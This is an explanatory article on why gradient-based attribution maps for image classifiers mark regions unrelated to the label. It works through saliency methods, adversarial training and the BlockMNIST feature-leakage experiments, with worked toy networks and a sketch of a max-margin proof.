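# Why gradient attribution methods credit uninformative image regions

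## What gradient attributions measure and what counts as uninformative

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class it can recognise, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". Most classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers alone why an image received its label. An attribution method takes one image and one class and produces an attribution map, an array with one score per pixel, meant to show how much each pixel mattered to the output. Gradient attribution methods compute these scores from derivatives, so a pixel scores high if a small change in it would change the output a lot. Engineers use the maps to debug models, and doctors may use them to check which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

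Gradient attribution maps often give high scores to image regions whose content has nothing to do with the label. Several mechanisms cause this error, and networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes to their input often show much less of it than ordinary networks.

### From pixels to logits and back

A neural network computes in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer gives a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

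The input gradient is the derivative of one logit with respect to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to make saliency maps for deep image classifiers. They started from a linear model with score $S(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel affects the score. A deep network is nonlinear, but near a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives at that image. The map gives each pixel the absolute value of its derivative or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across its three colour channels. One backward pass yields the whole map.

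A network with three pixels and two hidden units is enough to see the procedure:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3 - 1), \quad S = h_1 + 4h_2$$

For the image (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), the first unit receives 1.4 and outputs 1.4. The second receives −0.3 and outputs zero, so the logit is 1.4. In the backward pass, a ReLU passes the derivative through if its input was positive and sets it to zero otherwise. Only the first unit had a positive input, so the gradient is (2, −1, 0) and the third pixel gets a score of zero.

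Brightening the third pixel to 0.9 gives the second unit an input of 0.1, which activates it. The logit rises to 1.8 and the gradient becomes (2, 3, 4). The third pixel now ranks first by gradient instead of last, though the network and the other two pixels are unchanged. An input gradient describes the network's response near one image, and in a ReLU network that response can change abruptly a short distance away.

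### Repairs to the plain gradient

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that such jumps explain why gradient maps look noisy. They followed the derivatives for a single pixel along a path so short that a person could not tell its two ends apart, with the classifier correct all the way, and saw them fluctuate strongly. Their method averages the maps $M$ of many noisy copies of the image:

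$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and beyond about 50 copies the maps hardly changed.

Integrated Gradients addresses a different weakness, saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the one-pixel network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it has already levelled off at $x = 1$, so the gradient at 2 is zero. The pixel made all the difference and gets no credit. Their remedy is to average the gradient along the straight line from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, to the actual image, and to multiply by the change in the pixel:

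$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the saturated example, this gives the pixel the correct score of 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, a property called completeness. For the brightened three-pixel image, they are roughly 1.60, −0.13 and 0.33, which sum to the logit of 1.8. The first pixel now scores highest, instead of the third as with the plain gradient, because the second hidden unit is active only for the last eleventh of the path.

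Because of the multiplication, a pixel that equals the baseline always scores zero, so with a black baseline, a black ball on a white background always scores zero too. Smilkov and colleagues point out that multiplying by the image can also add the image's edges to a map that had none.

The experiments also involve four other methods. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, applied deconvolution to trained classifiers. It sends a unit's activation back to the pixels and keeps only positive backward signals at each ReLU, regardless of the forward input. Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, blocks the signal if either the forward input or the backward signal is negative. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced, passes the output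 score back layer by layer. It divides each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, keeping the total constant. Occlusion needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed.

These methods are old by the standards of the field but are still used as baselines. *Playing the network backward* (2026), for example, compares a new attribution method with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

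### The assumption and three ways to be unimportant

Reading a gradient map as a map of importance assumes that pixels with a larger gradient magnitude are more relevant to the model's prediction than pixels with a smaller one. This assumption usually goes unstated, but Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) state it explicitly in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* and rank pixels by the absolute value of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients need the same assumption, but with an averaged gradient in place of the raw one.

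The term "relevant" is ambiguous, and so is a low attribution score. A low score could be taken to mean that the region's content is independent of the label, that the model does not use the region, or that the output does not respond to small changes there. A gradient measures only the response to small changes, so the other two readings are inferences.

Suppose every image has two pixels, both equal to 2 in class 1 and 0 in class 0, so either pixel alone determines the label. The network computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1)$, the saturating function from above, and ignores $x_2$. On a class 1 image, both derivatives are zero. Yet changing $x_1$ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, while changing $x_2$ to 0 has no effect. The two pixels therefore receive the same score of zero, even though both are fully informative and the model depends entirely on $x_1$.

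A high score can also mislead. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the first feature equals the label minus the second, $x_1 = y - x_2$, and $x_2$ is independent of the label. The best linear model adds the two features with equal weights and recovers $y$ exactly. If $y$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0.3, then $x_1$ is 0.7 and the output is 1. Raising $x_2$ to 0.4 while holding $x_1$ fixed raises the output to 1.1, so the gradient for $x_2$ is 1, the same as for $x_1$. In the data, however, for a given label, any rise in $x_2$ comes with an equal fall in $x_1$, so the output doesn't vary with $x_2$. The model gives $x_2$ a weight only to cancel its contribution to $x_1$. Haufe and colleagues conclude that the phrase "using a feature" is in doubt for such features, which statisticians call suppressors.

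The example also shows that "independent of the label" can mean two things. On its own, $x_2$ gives no information about $y$, but it determines $y$ once $x_1$ is known. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for feature importance, distinguishes marginal association, which considers a feature by itself, from conditional association, which considers it given other features. Here, a region is uninformative if its content is marginally independent of the label. A pattern that is the same in every image is uninformative in both senses.

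The kind of importance a map should show depends on what its reader wants to know. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) gives an example from genetics. Lasso regression, which keeps few features, tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. An attribution that sticks closely to the fitted model credits only that gene, which is what an engineer debugging the regression would want. A biologist would want a variant that spreads credit across the group, because the study recovered more of the truly relevant genes that way.

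*Rule of Thumb* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of a feature's importance, how sensitive the output is to the feature and how predictive the feature is, and classes the existing methods for explaining single predictions as sensitivity methods. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes statistical, predictive, functional and causal irrelevance and sorts methods by which of these they can detect. Haufe and colleagues propose, as a minimum requirement, that a feature should receive a significant score only if it is associated with the label.

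Defenders of gradients can argue that the maps are meant to describe the model, not the data. This is a reasonable defense of high scores for suppressors, because the model does give them weight. It is a weaker defense of how people use the maps, since a radiologist who sees a highlighted patch of tissue will take it as evidence about disease. If a region is independent of the label and blanking it out leaves the model's predictions unchanged, a high score is an error under either interpretation, at least if the map is supposed to show what the prediction relied on.

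### Uninformative here, or uninformative everywhere

Objects appear in different places in different images. A dog may stand on the left of one photograph and on the right of another, so the same pixel position can be decisive in one and show empty grass in the other.

Suppose each image in a dataset has three pixels and a label of +1 or −1. A coin toss decides whether the first or second pixel holds the label's value, and the other is set to 0. The third pixel always holds random noise. Across the dataset, the first two positions are informative and the third is not. In the single image (0, 1, 0.4), however, only the second pixel carries the label. Given that the coin put the label there, the first pixel would be 0 for either label. Independence is a property of a distribution, not of one image, so judging whether a pixel is informative in a single image always requires holding fixed which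 pixel carries the label.

The sum $x_1 + x_2$ classifies these images perfectly, and its gradient is (1, 1, 0) for every image. This gradient correctly identifies which positions matter across the dataset, but as an explanation of this one prediction, it credits a pixel with nothing in it. Attribution maps are meant to explain single predictions, so they have to meet the per-image standard. A map can fail that standard even if it avoids every position that is uninformative across the dataset.

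### Standard and adversarial training

Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. A standard model minimises the average loss on unaltered images, and small changes to an image can make it misclassify that image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traces this fragility to the large number of pixels. If each of $n$ inputs shifts by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, a linear score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so a shift of 0.007 in each, too small to see, raises the score by about $1{,}000m$.

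Adversarial training prepares the network for such changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that increases the loss most, and the outer part finds parameters that keep the loss low despite that perturbation. The meaning of the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget in this norm permits a small change to every pixel. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an attack can concentrate an L2 budget on a few pixels. Budgets in the two norms are not comparable. For example, a change of 0.05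 in every pixel of a 28 by 28 image has an L-infinity norm of 0.05 and an L2 norm of 1.4.

Finding the worst perturbation exactly is too hard for a deep network, so training relies on approximate attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each, and uses a projection $\Pi$ to pull the image back whenever it leaves the allowed set:

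$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

This is the L-infinity version. For an L2 budget, the step usually follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length.

The three-pixel network shows why PGD's extra steps help. The brightened image (0.8, 0.2, 0.9) has a logit of 1.8, and the goal of the attack is to make the logit as low as possible within an L-infinity budget of 0.1. One FGSM step lowers all three pixels by 0.1 and brings the logit to 1.3. Partway through that step, however, the second hidden unit switches off, and darkening the second pixel any further raises the logit. Four PGD steps of 0.05 reach 1.2 because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and so detects the change of sign.

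Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Under their strongest attacks, their best networks kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and more than 89% on MNIST (handwritten digits).

Adversarial attacks and gradient attributions use nearly the same quantity. FGSM uses the sign of the loss gradient, and a gradient map uses the size of the logit gradient. In a linear two-class model, the worst L-infinity attack of size $\varepsilon$ reduces the score's margin by exactly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient values, so adversarial training penalizes sensitivity to every pixel. This holds only approximately for deep networks, but it is one reason to expect robust models to produce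 different gradient maps from standard models.

### Why the informative region has to be known

Nobody can tell whether a strange attribution map of a natural photograph is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues show a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where Integrated Gradients also marks pixels on the leaf. The method may have failed, or the network may have learned that these butterflies sit on leaves, in which case the map is correct. They found no empirical test that could separate faults in the method from faults in the model, or either of these from the side effects of altering the image, so they turned to axioms instead. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye because they had no correct answers to compare them with.

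A hand-drawn outline of the object may not show which regions are informative to the model, because the model may also use the background. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a mask around a bird, which is not ground truth if the model also relies on what surrounds the bird. Yang (2019) addressed this problem in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* by building a dataset and models in which the relative importance of features is known in advance.

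Such a test requires knowing where the label information is and ensuring that the model depends on it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) ensures this dependence by reassigning labels so that an image's original content predicts them poorly, then adding a local mark, such as a watermark, that predicts them well. A model can then reach high accuracy only by using the mark. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead defines the correct answer by intervening on groups of inputs. Constructed images cannot reproduce everything about real ones, as Haufe and colleagues concede, but a single clear counterexample is enough to refute a general assumption. Shah and colleagues looked for such a counterexample in images that pair a handwritten digit with a meaningless pattern.

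## Digits paired with a meaningless pattern: the BlockMNIST experiment

Each image in Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST dataset consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. The signal block is a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, and that digit is the image's class. The null block shows a square with both its diagonals, regardless of the class. Either block is equally likely to be on top.

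In BlockMNIST, as in ordinary photographs, the object's position varies, and the object shares low-level patterns such as edges with its surroundings, although an edge alone gives no clue to the label. The null block therefore has strokes, as a digit does, so if an attribution map leaves it unmarked, the reason can't be that the block is blank.

Neither the square nor its position depends on the label. The position could still help a classifier find the digit, because a square on top means the digit is at the bottom. One therefore can't call a high score in the null block an error without knowing that the classifier doesn't need the square to find the digit.

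Shah and colleagues trained two kinds of network. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every unit takes input from all the pixels or from all the units in the layer below. ResNet18 is an 18-layer convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, applying the same weights at every position. Both standard and robust models reached 99.99% accuracy on test images. The researchers infer that the predictions depend only on the signal block. Accuracy alone can't show that, since a network that reads the digit well could still respond to the square. They got stronger evidence by setting every pixel of the null block to zero. The predictions stayed the same on almost every image, which wouldn't have happened if the networks needed the square to find the digit.

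This check compares predicted labels, not logits, so a network could pass it even if the square changed the logit slightly. But a map meant to explain why the network chose "0" over "1" should still place its high scores in the signal block.

### Standard models mark both blocks

Shah and colleagues show the input gradients for 40 images, and on all of them the standard MLP and the standard ResNet18 give high scores to both the digit and the null block. The robust models, an MLP with an L2 budget of 4 and a ResNet18 with a budget of 2, give high scores to the digit but not the null block. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 4 is enough to turn 16 black pixels fully white, and a budget of 2 is enough for four.

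To supplement visual inspection, Shah and colleagues ranked the 1,568 pixels of each test image by gradient size, selected the top pixels at cut-offs from 2.5% to 30% (about 39 to 470 pixels), and computed the share that fell in the null block. Each block has 784 pixels, so even the largest selection could fit inside the signal block. A perfect map would score 0 and a random one about 0.5. Averaged over the test set, the share was much higher for standard models than for robust ones in both architectures.

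The paper calls this a proxy for leakage, but it is coarse because it doesn't measure how large the gradients are or what shapes they form. A map of pure noise and a map with a crisp digit in each block would both score one half, though they would need quite different explanations. Telling them apart still requires looking at the maps.

A 0 and a 1 are unusually easy to distinguish, so the result might have been specific to that pair. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2 against 4, with 3 against 7, and with all ten digits as separate classes. Each time, the attributions highlighted the null block for standard models but not for robust ones. The robust models for 3 against 7 used an L-infinity budget of 0.15 instead of an L2 budget, so the benefit doesn't depend on one way of measuring perturbations. All the repeats used the same layout, with two possible positions and one unchanging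 pattern. Shah and colleagues also tested natural images by deleting pixels and retraining the networks. Robust models did better there too, but nobody knew in advance which regions of those images were informative.

### Feature leakage and a dataset that removes it

Shah and colleagues propose that these errors occur because the gradient marks places where informative features appear in other images in the dataset, as well as where they appear in the current one. They call this feature leakage. Suppose the digit is at the bottom of an image. The top half is irrelevant to that image's label, but the digit was at the top in about half of the training images, so the network had to learn to recognize digits there. Under this hypothesis, the gradient would mark the top half too.

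The coin-toss classifier $x_1 + x_2$ leaks in this way. A version with digit templates shows how the same thing could happen in a network that passes the blanking check. Let $w$ be a template for one block, with positive weights where 1s tend to have ink and negative weights where 0s do. Multiply each pixel of the top block by its template weight and add up the results to get a match score $t$, and do the same for the bottom block to get $b$. Suppose, for simplicity, that a 1 gives a match of 1, a 0 gives −1 and the square gives 0, because its strokes cross positive and negative weights equally. The classifier adds the two matches,

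$$S = t + b = w \cdot x_{\text{top}} + w \cdot x_{\text{bottom}}$$

and answers "1" if $S$ is positive. It is always right under these assumptions, and blanking the square changes nothing, because the square contributed zero. Yet the gradient is $w$ in both blocks. The map shows the outline of the digit template on top of the square.

This classifier couldn't avoid leaking because it is linear. An MLP or a ResNet18 can respond to one block and not the other, but the hypothesis is that standard training doesn't make them do so. Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for very wide networks on a simplified dataset.

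They also tested the hypothesis. If leakage causes the error, the error should disappear when no training image has a digit in the lower half. They built BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always at the top and the null block always at the bottom, and trained standard models on it. The gradients highlighted the digit but not the null block, and the share of top-ranked pixels in the null block fell well below its level on BlockMNIST. The maps for the other digit pairs and the ten-class version changed in the same way.

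This comparison is good evidence because it changes the training data but keeps the architecture and the type of training the same. It also counts against a simpler explanation, that gradients just trace edges, because the square has the same edges in both datasets but gets high scores in only one.

The BlockMNIST-Top result is less decisive about the exact cause. Fixing the digit's position also fixes the square's, so each pixel in the lower half has the same value in every image. Such pixels can't help separate the classes, so training gives the model no reason to be sensitive to them. A stricter test would keep the digit on top but vary the lower half at random, for instance among several meaningless patterns. If the lower half of the attribution maps still stayed dark, the cause would have to be the absence of digits there rather than the lack of variation.

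### Why the convolutional network does not recognise a digit that has moved

ResNet18's gradient does not leak on BlockMNIST-Top, which may seem odd. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so one might expect it to be translation-invariant, meaning that it recognises a digit wherever it appears. A network trained only on digits at the top would then also react to digit-like strokes at the bottom, and its gradient would leak.

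Shah and colleagues checked this by testing the BlockMNIST-Top models on images with the digit at the bottom. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models had learned to recognise a digit at the top, but this ability hardly carried over to the bottom. Since the square moves to the top when the digit moves down, part of the drop may come from the square appearing where the digit was during training.

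Shah and colleagues base their explanation on the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence a given unit. A convolutional network is translation-invariant only when the object's distance from the image boundary is at least the size of the final layer's receptive field. In BlockMNIST the digits lie near the top or bottom boundary, and ResNet18's receptive field is large. Shah and colleagues cite Kayhan and van Gemert, who found that convolutional networks use boundary effects to learn filters that respond only at particular absolute positions.

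The drop in accuracy therefore fits the change in the maps, since the models can barely read a digit at the bottom and their gradients there are small. This dependence on position also limits how far the remedy would generalise. A truly translation-invariant network might leak even if every training image had its object in the same place, because learning to read a digit in one position would make it sensitive to digits in every position.

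### Other attribution methods leak too

The experiment also tested five other methods on the same models: Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad at three noise levels, guided backpropagation, LRP, and occlusion with patches of 5 and 10 pixels. On standard models trained on BlockMNIST, all five marked the null block as well as the digit. On BlockMNIST-Top, and on robust models, they marked only the digit, apart from some strange results for LRP. This comparison is visual, without the pixel counts reported for plain gradients.

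The template classifier helps explain why the usual repairs don't work here. Its gradient is $w$ at every image, so SmoothGrad's average is also $w$. Smoothing can't remove this kind of leakage because the leakage isn't noise.

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would multiply each template weight by the pixel's brightness. Only the square's strokes are bright, so only they would get scores, some positive and some negative. These scores would add up to zero, as completeness requires when the square contributes nothing to the output. But a map of their absolute values would show a bright square, which is even easier to mistake for evidence than the outline of a digit.

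Occlusion, which needs no derivatives, is the most surprising case because blanking the whole null block almost never changes the prediction. The template classifier shows how covering part of the block can still matter. The square's positive and negative contributions cancel, so removing the whole square has no effect, but covering one corner removes some contributions without the ones that balance them, and the logit shifts. Real networks may not work exactly like this, but the occlusion maps suggest that the outputs of standard models react to parts of the square even though the predicted label doesn't depend on it. If so, the problem lies partly in how these networks respond to their input, not only in using derivatives to describe that response.

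On BlockMNIST-Top, guided backpropagation left the square dark, so in this case its maps did depend on the training data. Shah and colleagues note that it had failed earlier tests, in which its maps changed little after researchers randomised the network's weights or labels. Those failures suggested that the method might trace edges regardless of what the network has learned.

LRP behaved differently from the other methods, but only on ResNet18. On some BlockMNIST images it marked only the null block and missed the digit. It still marked the null block on BlockMNIST-Top, where the other methods had stopped doing so, and it did the same on the robust ResNet18. Feature leakage can't explain this, because BlockMNIST-Top has no digits at the bottom to leak from. The authors call the results surprising and don't explain them. LRP had no such trouble with the MLP, so the cause may be how its sharing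 rules handle the ResNet architecture. Whatever the cause, neither a fixed object position nor adversarial training made this network's LRP maps reliable.

### Noise from random initialisation

Training starts from random weights, so a network's first gradients are also random. If some of that randomness survived training, it could produce high scores anywhere in the image, including the null block. Shah and colleagues considered this as a rival explanation for the poor gradients of standard models.

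Shah and colleagues compared the gradient of every pixel before and after training on four sets of natural images. If the initial noise had survived, the two values would be correlated. They report correlations of −0.0019 for ImageNet-10 (ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes), 0.0001 for CIFAR-10, 0.0025 for Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 0.0092 for SVHN (photographed house numbers), all practically zero. They conclude that random initialisation has little effect on the final gradients.

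They also state that gradients grow at least tenfold during training, which would make any remnant of the initial gradients negligible. The plots, as labelled, show the opposite. The values on their axes reach about ±3 before training but only ±0.01 to ±0.4 after it. Either someone swapped the labels or the gradients shrank. The correlations are the same either way, so that part of the argument is more reliable.

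Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. They trained 30 ResNet18 networks on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten ImageNet classes, changing only the random choices in training. Their accuracies were similar, between 87.4% and 89.1%, but their gradient maps for the same photograph differed considerably. For a picture of a golf ball, the areas marked in two of the networks' maps hardly overlapped.

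To quantify this, they computed each pixel's mean gradient $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across the networks, and divided the overall size of one by that of the other:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma \rVert_2}$$

A signal-to-noise ratio below 1 means that a single network's map contains more variation from training than signal shared by all the networks. For input gradients, the ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59 across three architectures and two datasets. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had somewhat higher ratios, but these also stayed below 1. For ResNet18 on Imagenette, they were 0.70 and 0.68, compared with 0.59 for input gradients.

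This variation comes partly from the initial weights and partly from other random choices, mainly the order of the training images. Woerl and colleagues separated the two by training a set of networks from identical initial weights. The ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830, so initialisation affects the final gradients.

If a map is a common part plus independent noise, the common part makes up $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1+\mathrm{SNR}^2)$ of the map's squared size. This share is about 33% for networks with different starting weights and 41% for networks with the same ones. By this rough estimate, the choice of starting weights accounts for about 8% of the squared size, and the remaining randomness of training for nearly 60%.

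The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Shah and colleagues found that the final gradient doesn't resemble the initial one, while Woerl and colleagues found that networks with different starting weights end up with different gradients. The starting weights can influence which of many good solutions training reaches without leaving any visible trace of the initial gradient in the final one. But the second finding contradicts Shah and colleagues' broader conclusion that initialisation hardly matters for the final gradients.

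The narrower claim, that initialisation noise doesn't cause the high attribution in the null block, has better support, mostly from BlockMNIST-Top. Networks trained on that dataset also start from random weights, but their null blocks receive little attribution. If leftover randomness were the cause, those blocks should receive high attribution too. Network width is another reason to doubt that noise is the cause. Woerl and colleagues found less noise in wider networks, yet Shah and colleagues prove that leakage occurs in infinitely wide networks on their simplified dataset.

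The two errors also need different remedies. Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of many separately trained networks, and calculate that 30 networks raise the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5 times. Averaging reduces what differs between training runs. Leakage should be much the same in every run, since every network learns from the same images with digits in both positions, so averaging would probably make the leaked digit shapes clearer.

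### Whether the gradient is wrong

There is a serious objection to calling these attributions errors. A network trained on BlockMNIST has to read digits in both halves of the image, so drawing a digit over the square could well change its output. The network is therefore sensitive to the null block, and the gradient correctly reflects this. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines a saliency map as a counterfactual attribution for infinitesimal changes to each pixel independently, and an exactly computed gradient can't be wrong by that definition.

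Simonyan and colleagues interpreted their own maps in a similar way, saying that the size of the derivative indicates which pixels need to change least to affect the class score most. They added that one can expect such pixels to lie where the object is. For standard models on BlockMNIST, the interpretation holds, at least for small changes, but the expectation about location does not.

The objection is right about the derivative, but the example of drawing a digit doesn't justify it. Drawing a digit is a large change, and a gradient describes only small ones. Compare the template classifier with a second one that ignores weak matches:

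$$S' = g(t) + g(b), \qquad g(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z - 0.5)$$

If an image has a 1 on top and the square at the bottom, then $t = 1$ and $b = 0$. The template classifier gives 1 and the new one gives 0.5, so both answer "1". Drawing a 0 over the square changes $b$ to −1 and lowers both scores to exactly zero, so the drawn digit cancels the evidence from the real one in either classifier. But on the original image, the new classifier's gradient in the null block is zero, while the template classifier's is not. A faint stroke that lowers $b$ by 0.1 reduces the template classifier's score to 0.9 and has no effect on the new classifier's score.

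Robust models on BlockMNIST resemble the second classifier. They classify digits in both positions with 99.99% accuracy, so a digit drawn over the square would presumably affect them too, but their gradient maps are dark over the null block. The high scores there in standard models therefore reflect how those models react to faint, partial strokes, since the possibility of a digit appearing there isn't enough to produce them. By the same reasoning, a dark null block in a robust model's map doesn't prove that nothing drawn there would affect its prediction.

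Shah and colleagues accept that the maps of standard models include counterfactual changes in the null block, and that this seems natural in hindsight. They reply that someone who looks at an attribution map typically wants to know which regions of this image were most relevant to the prediction. If digit-like features leak into the null block, that person can easily conclude that the square itself was highly relevant. This doesn't refute the textbook's definition, but it does show that the definition doesn't match what most users want to learn from a map.

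Later papers on BlockMNIST suggest that the worry was justified. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, describe feature leakage as a model wrongly giving importance to irrelevant features to achieve better accuracy. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) presents Integrated Gradients maps of an ordinary BlockMNIST model with 99.17% accuracy as a sign that the model "incorporates these artifacts into its decision-making process", and edits the network to correct this. Both papers treat attribution to the square as evidence that the model relies on it, but Shah and colleagues' networks showed such attribution even though blanking the square left almost every prediction unchanged.

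## A simplified dataset where leakage can be proved

The template classifier $t + b$ leaks because of its formula. It shows that a network could mark the null block without relying on it, but not that training would produce such a network. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset simple enough that they could prove what a trained network looks like.

### The data and the theorem

Each input consists of $d$ blocks, and each block is a short vector of numbers. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A random one of the first $d/2$ blocks holds the signal, a fixed vector $u^*$ of length 1 multiplied by the label. Every block also contains a little random noise:

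$$x = [\,\eta g_1,\ \dots,\ y u^* + \eta g_j,\ \dots,\ \eta g_d\,], \qquad j \in \{1, \dots, d/2\}$$

Here $j$ is the position of the signal, each $g_i$ is a random vector of length at most 1, and $\eta$ sets the noise level. The blocks in the second half never hold the signal.

The sign of $u^*$ corresponds to whether a BlockMNIST image contains a 0 or a 1, and the position $j$ to whether that digit is at the top or bottom. Shah and colleagues liken the second-half blocks to the square with diagonals. The empty blocks in the first half are a closer match, because the square appears where other images have a digit. The second-half blocks are more like the lower half of BlockMNIST-Top, where no image has a digit.

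The network is an MLP with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinitely many units. Shah and colleagues prove that if $\eta < 1/(10d)$, there is a max-margin classifier (defined below) whose input gradient has two properties for every input:

- It has the same nonzero length on each of the first $d/2$ blocks.
- It is zero on each of the last $d/2$ blocks.

They use the gradient of the loss, but with two classes this is the logit gradient multiplied by a single number, so the relative sizes of its components are the same.

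The gradient thus separates positions that matter in some inputs from positions that never matter, but it does not show which position matters in a given input. With ten blocks, it marks five equally, and in any one input four of those contain only noise.

In the simplified dataset, the gradient is zero in the second-half blocks even though they vary slightly ($\eta$ is below 0.01 for ten blocks). At least for this classifier, then, a lack of signal is enough to make the gradient zero, even when the blocks aren't constant. BlockMNIST-Top alone can't establish this, since the gradient in its lower half might be small only because nothing there varies.

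### Why equal weights win

The margin of a classifier $f$ is the smallest value of $y f(x)$ over the data, or its score on the input it handles worst. Larger weights would raise any network's margin, so networks can only be compared fairly at the same total weight size. The max-margin classifier has the largest margin for a given total weight size.

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, connected this classifier to training. They describe an infinitely wide network as a probability distribution $\nu$ over hidden units. Each unit has input weights $r$, a bias $b$ and an output weight $w$, with $w^2 + \lVert r \rVert^2 + b^2 = 1$, and the network's output is the average

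$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{(w, r, b) \sim \nu}\big[\,w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle r, x\rangle + b)\,\big]$$

If gradient descent on the logistic loss converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, so Shah and colleagues could skip training and look for that classifier directly.

Their proof starts with a guess at the answer and then checks it. The guessed network has only two kinds of unit. One adds up the match with $u^*$ over all the first-half blocks, and the other does the same with the signs reversed. The check is like finding the equilibrium of a game in which one player picks units and the other picks hard inputs. The hard inputs are those where the noise in every first-half block opposes the label as strongly as possible, with all positions and both labels equally common. The guess is right if no unit scores better on these inputs than the two in the guess, and no input gives the guessed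 network a smaller margin than these inputs do.

The key step is an averaging argument. If a unit has a larger weight on one position than on another, replacing both weights with their mean doesn't lower its average score on the hard inputs, because the signal is in each position equally often. But it does lower the sum of the squared weights, which leaves room to scale the whole unit up and raise its score. A unit with unequal weights therefore can't be the best one.

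Pooling has a large advantage in classifying clean data, even in a small case. With ten blocks of one number each and no noise, the best unit that pools all five positions has an average score of 0.204. The best unit that uses only one position reaches 0.071, because it contributes nothing, on balance, when the signal is elsewhere. A unit with a negative bias stays below 0.112, because the bias removes part of its output.

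### Ten inputs without noise

In this small case, each input has a single +1 or −1 in one of the first five places and zeros everywhere else. Write $s = x_1 + \dots + x_5$. Up to a constant factor, the max-margin classifier is

$$f_{\text{pool}}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-s + 1)$$

This equals $2s$ between $s = -1$ and $s = 1$. Clean inputs always have $s = \pm 1$, so the network is linear over the whole range between the two classes, like the coin-toss classifier $x_1 + x_2$.

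The gradient is equal on the first five inputs and zero on the last five. (At $s = 1$ one of the ReLUs is exactly at its kink, so the slope is 2 on one side and 1 on the other, but it is the same for all five inputs either way.)

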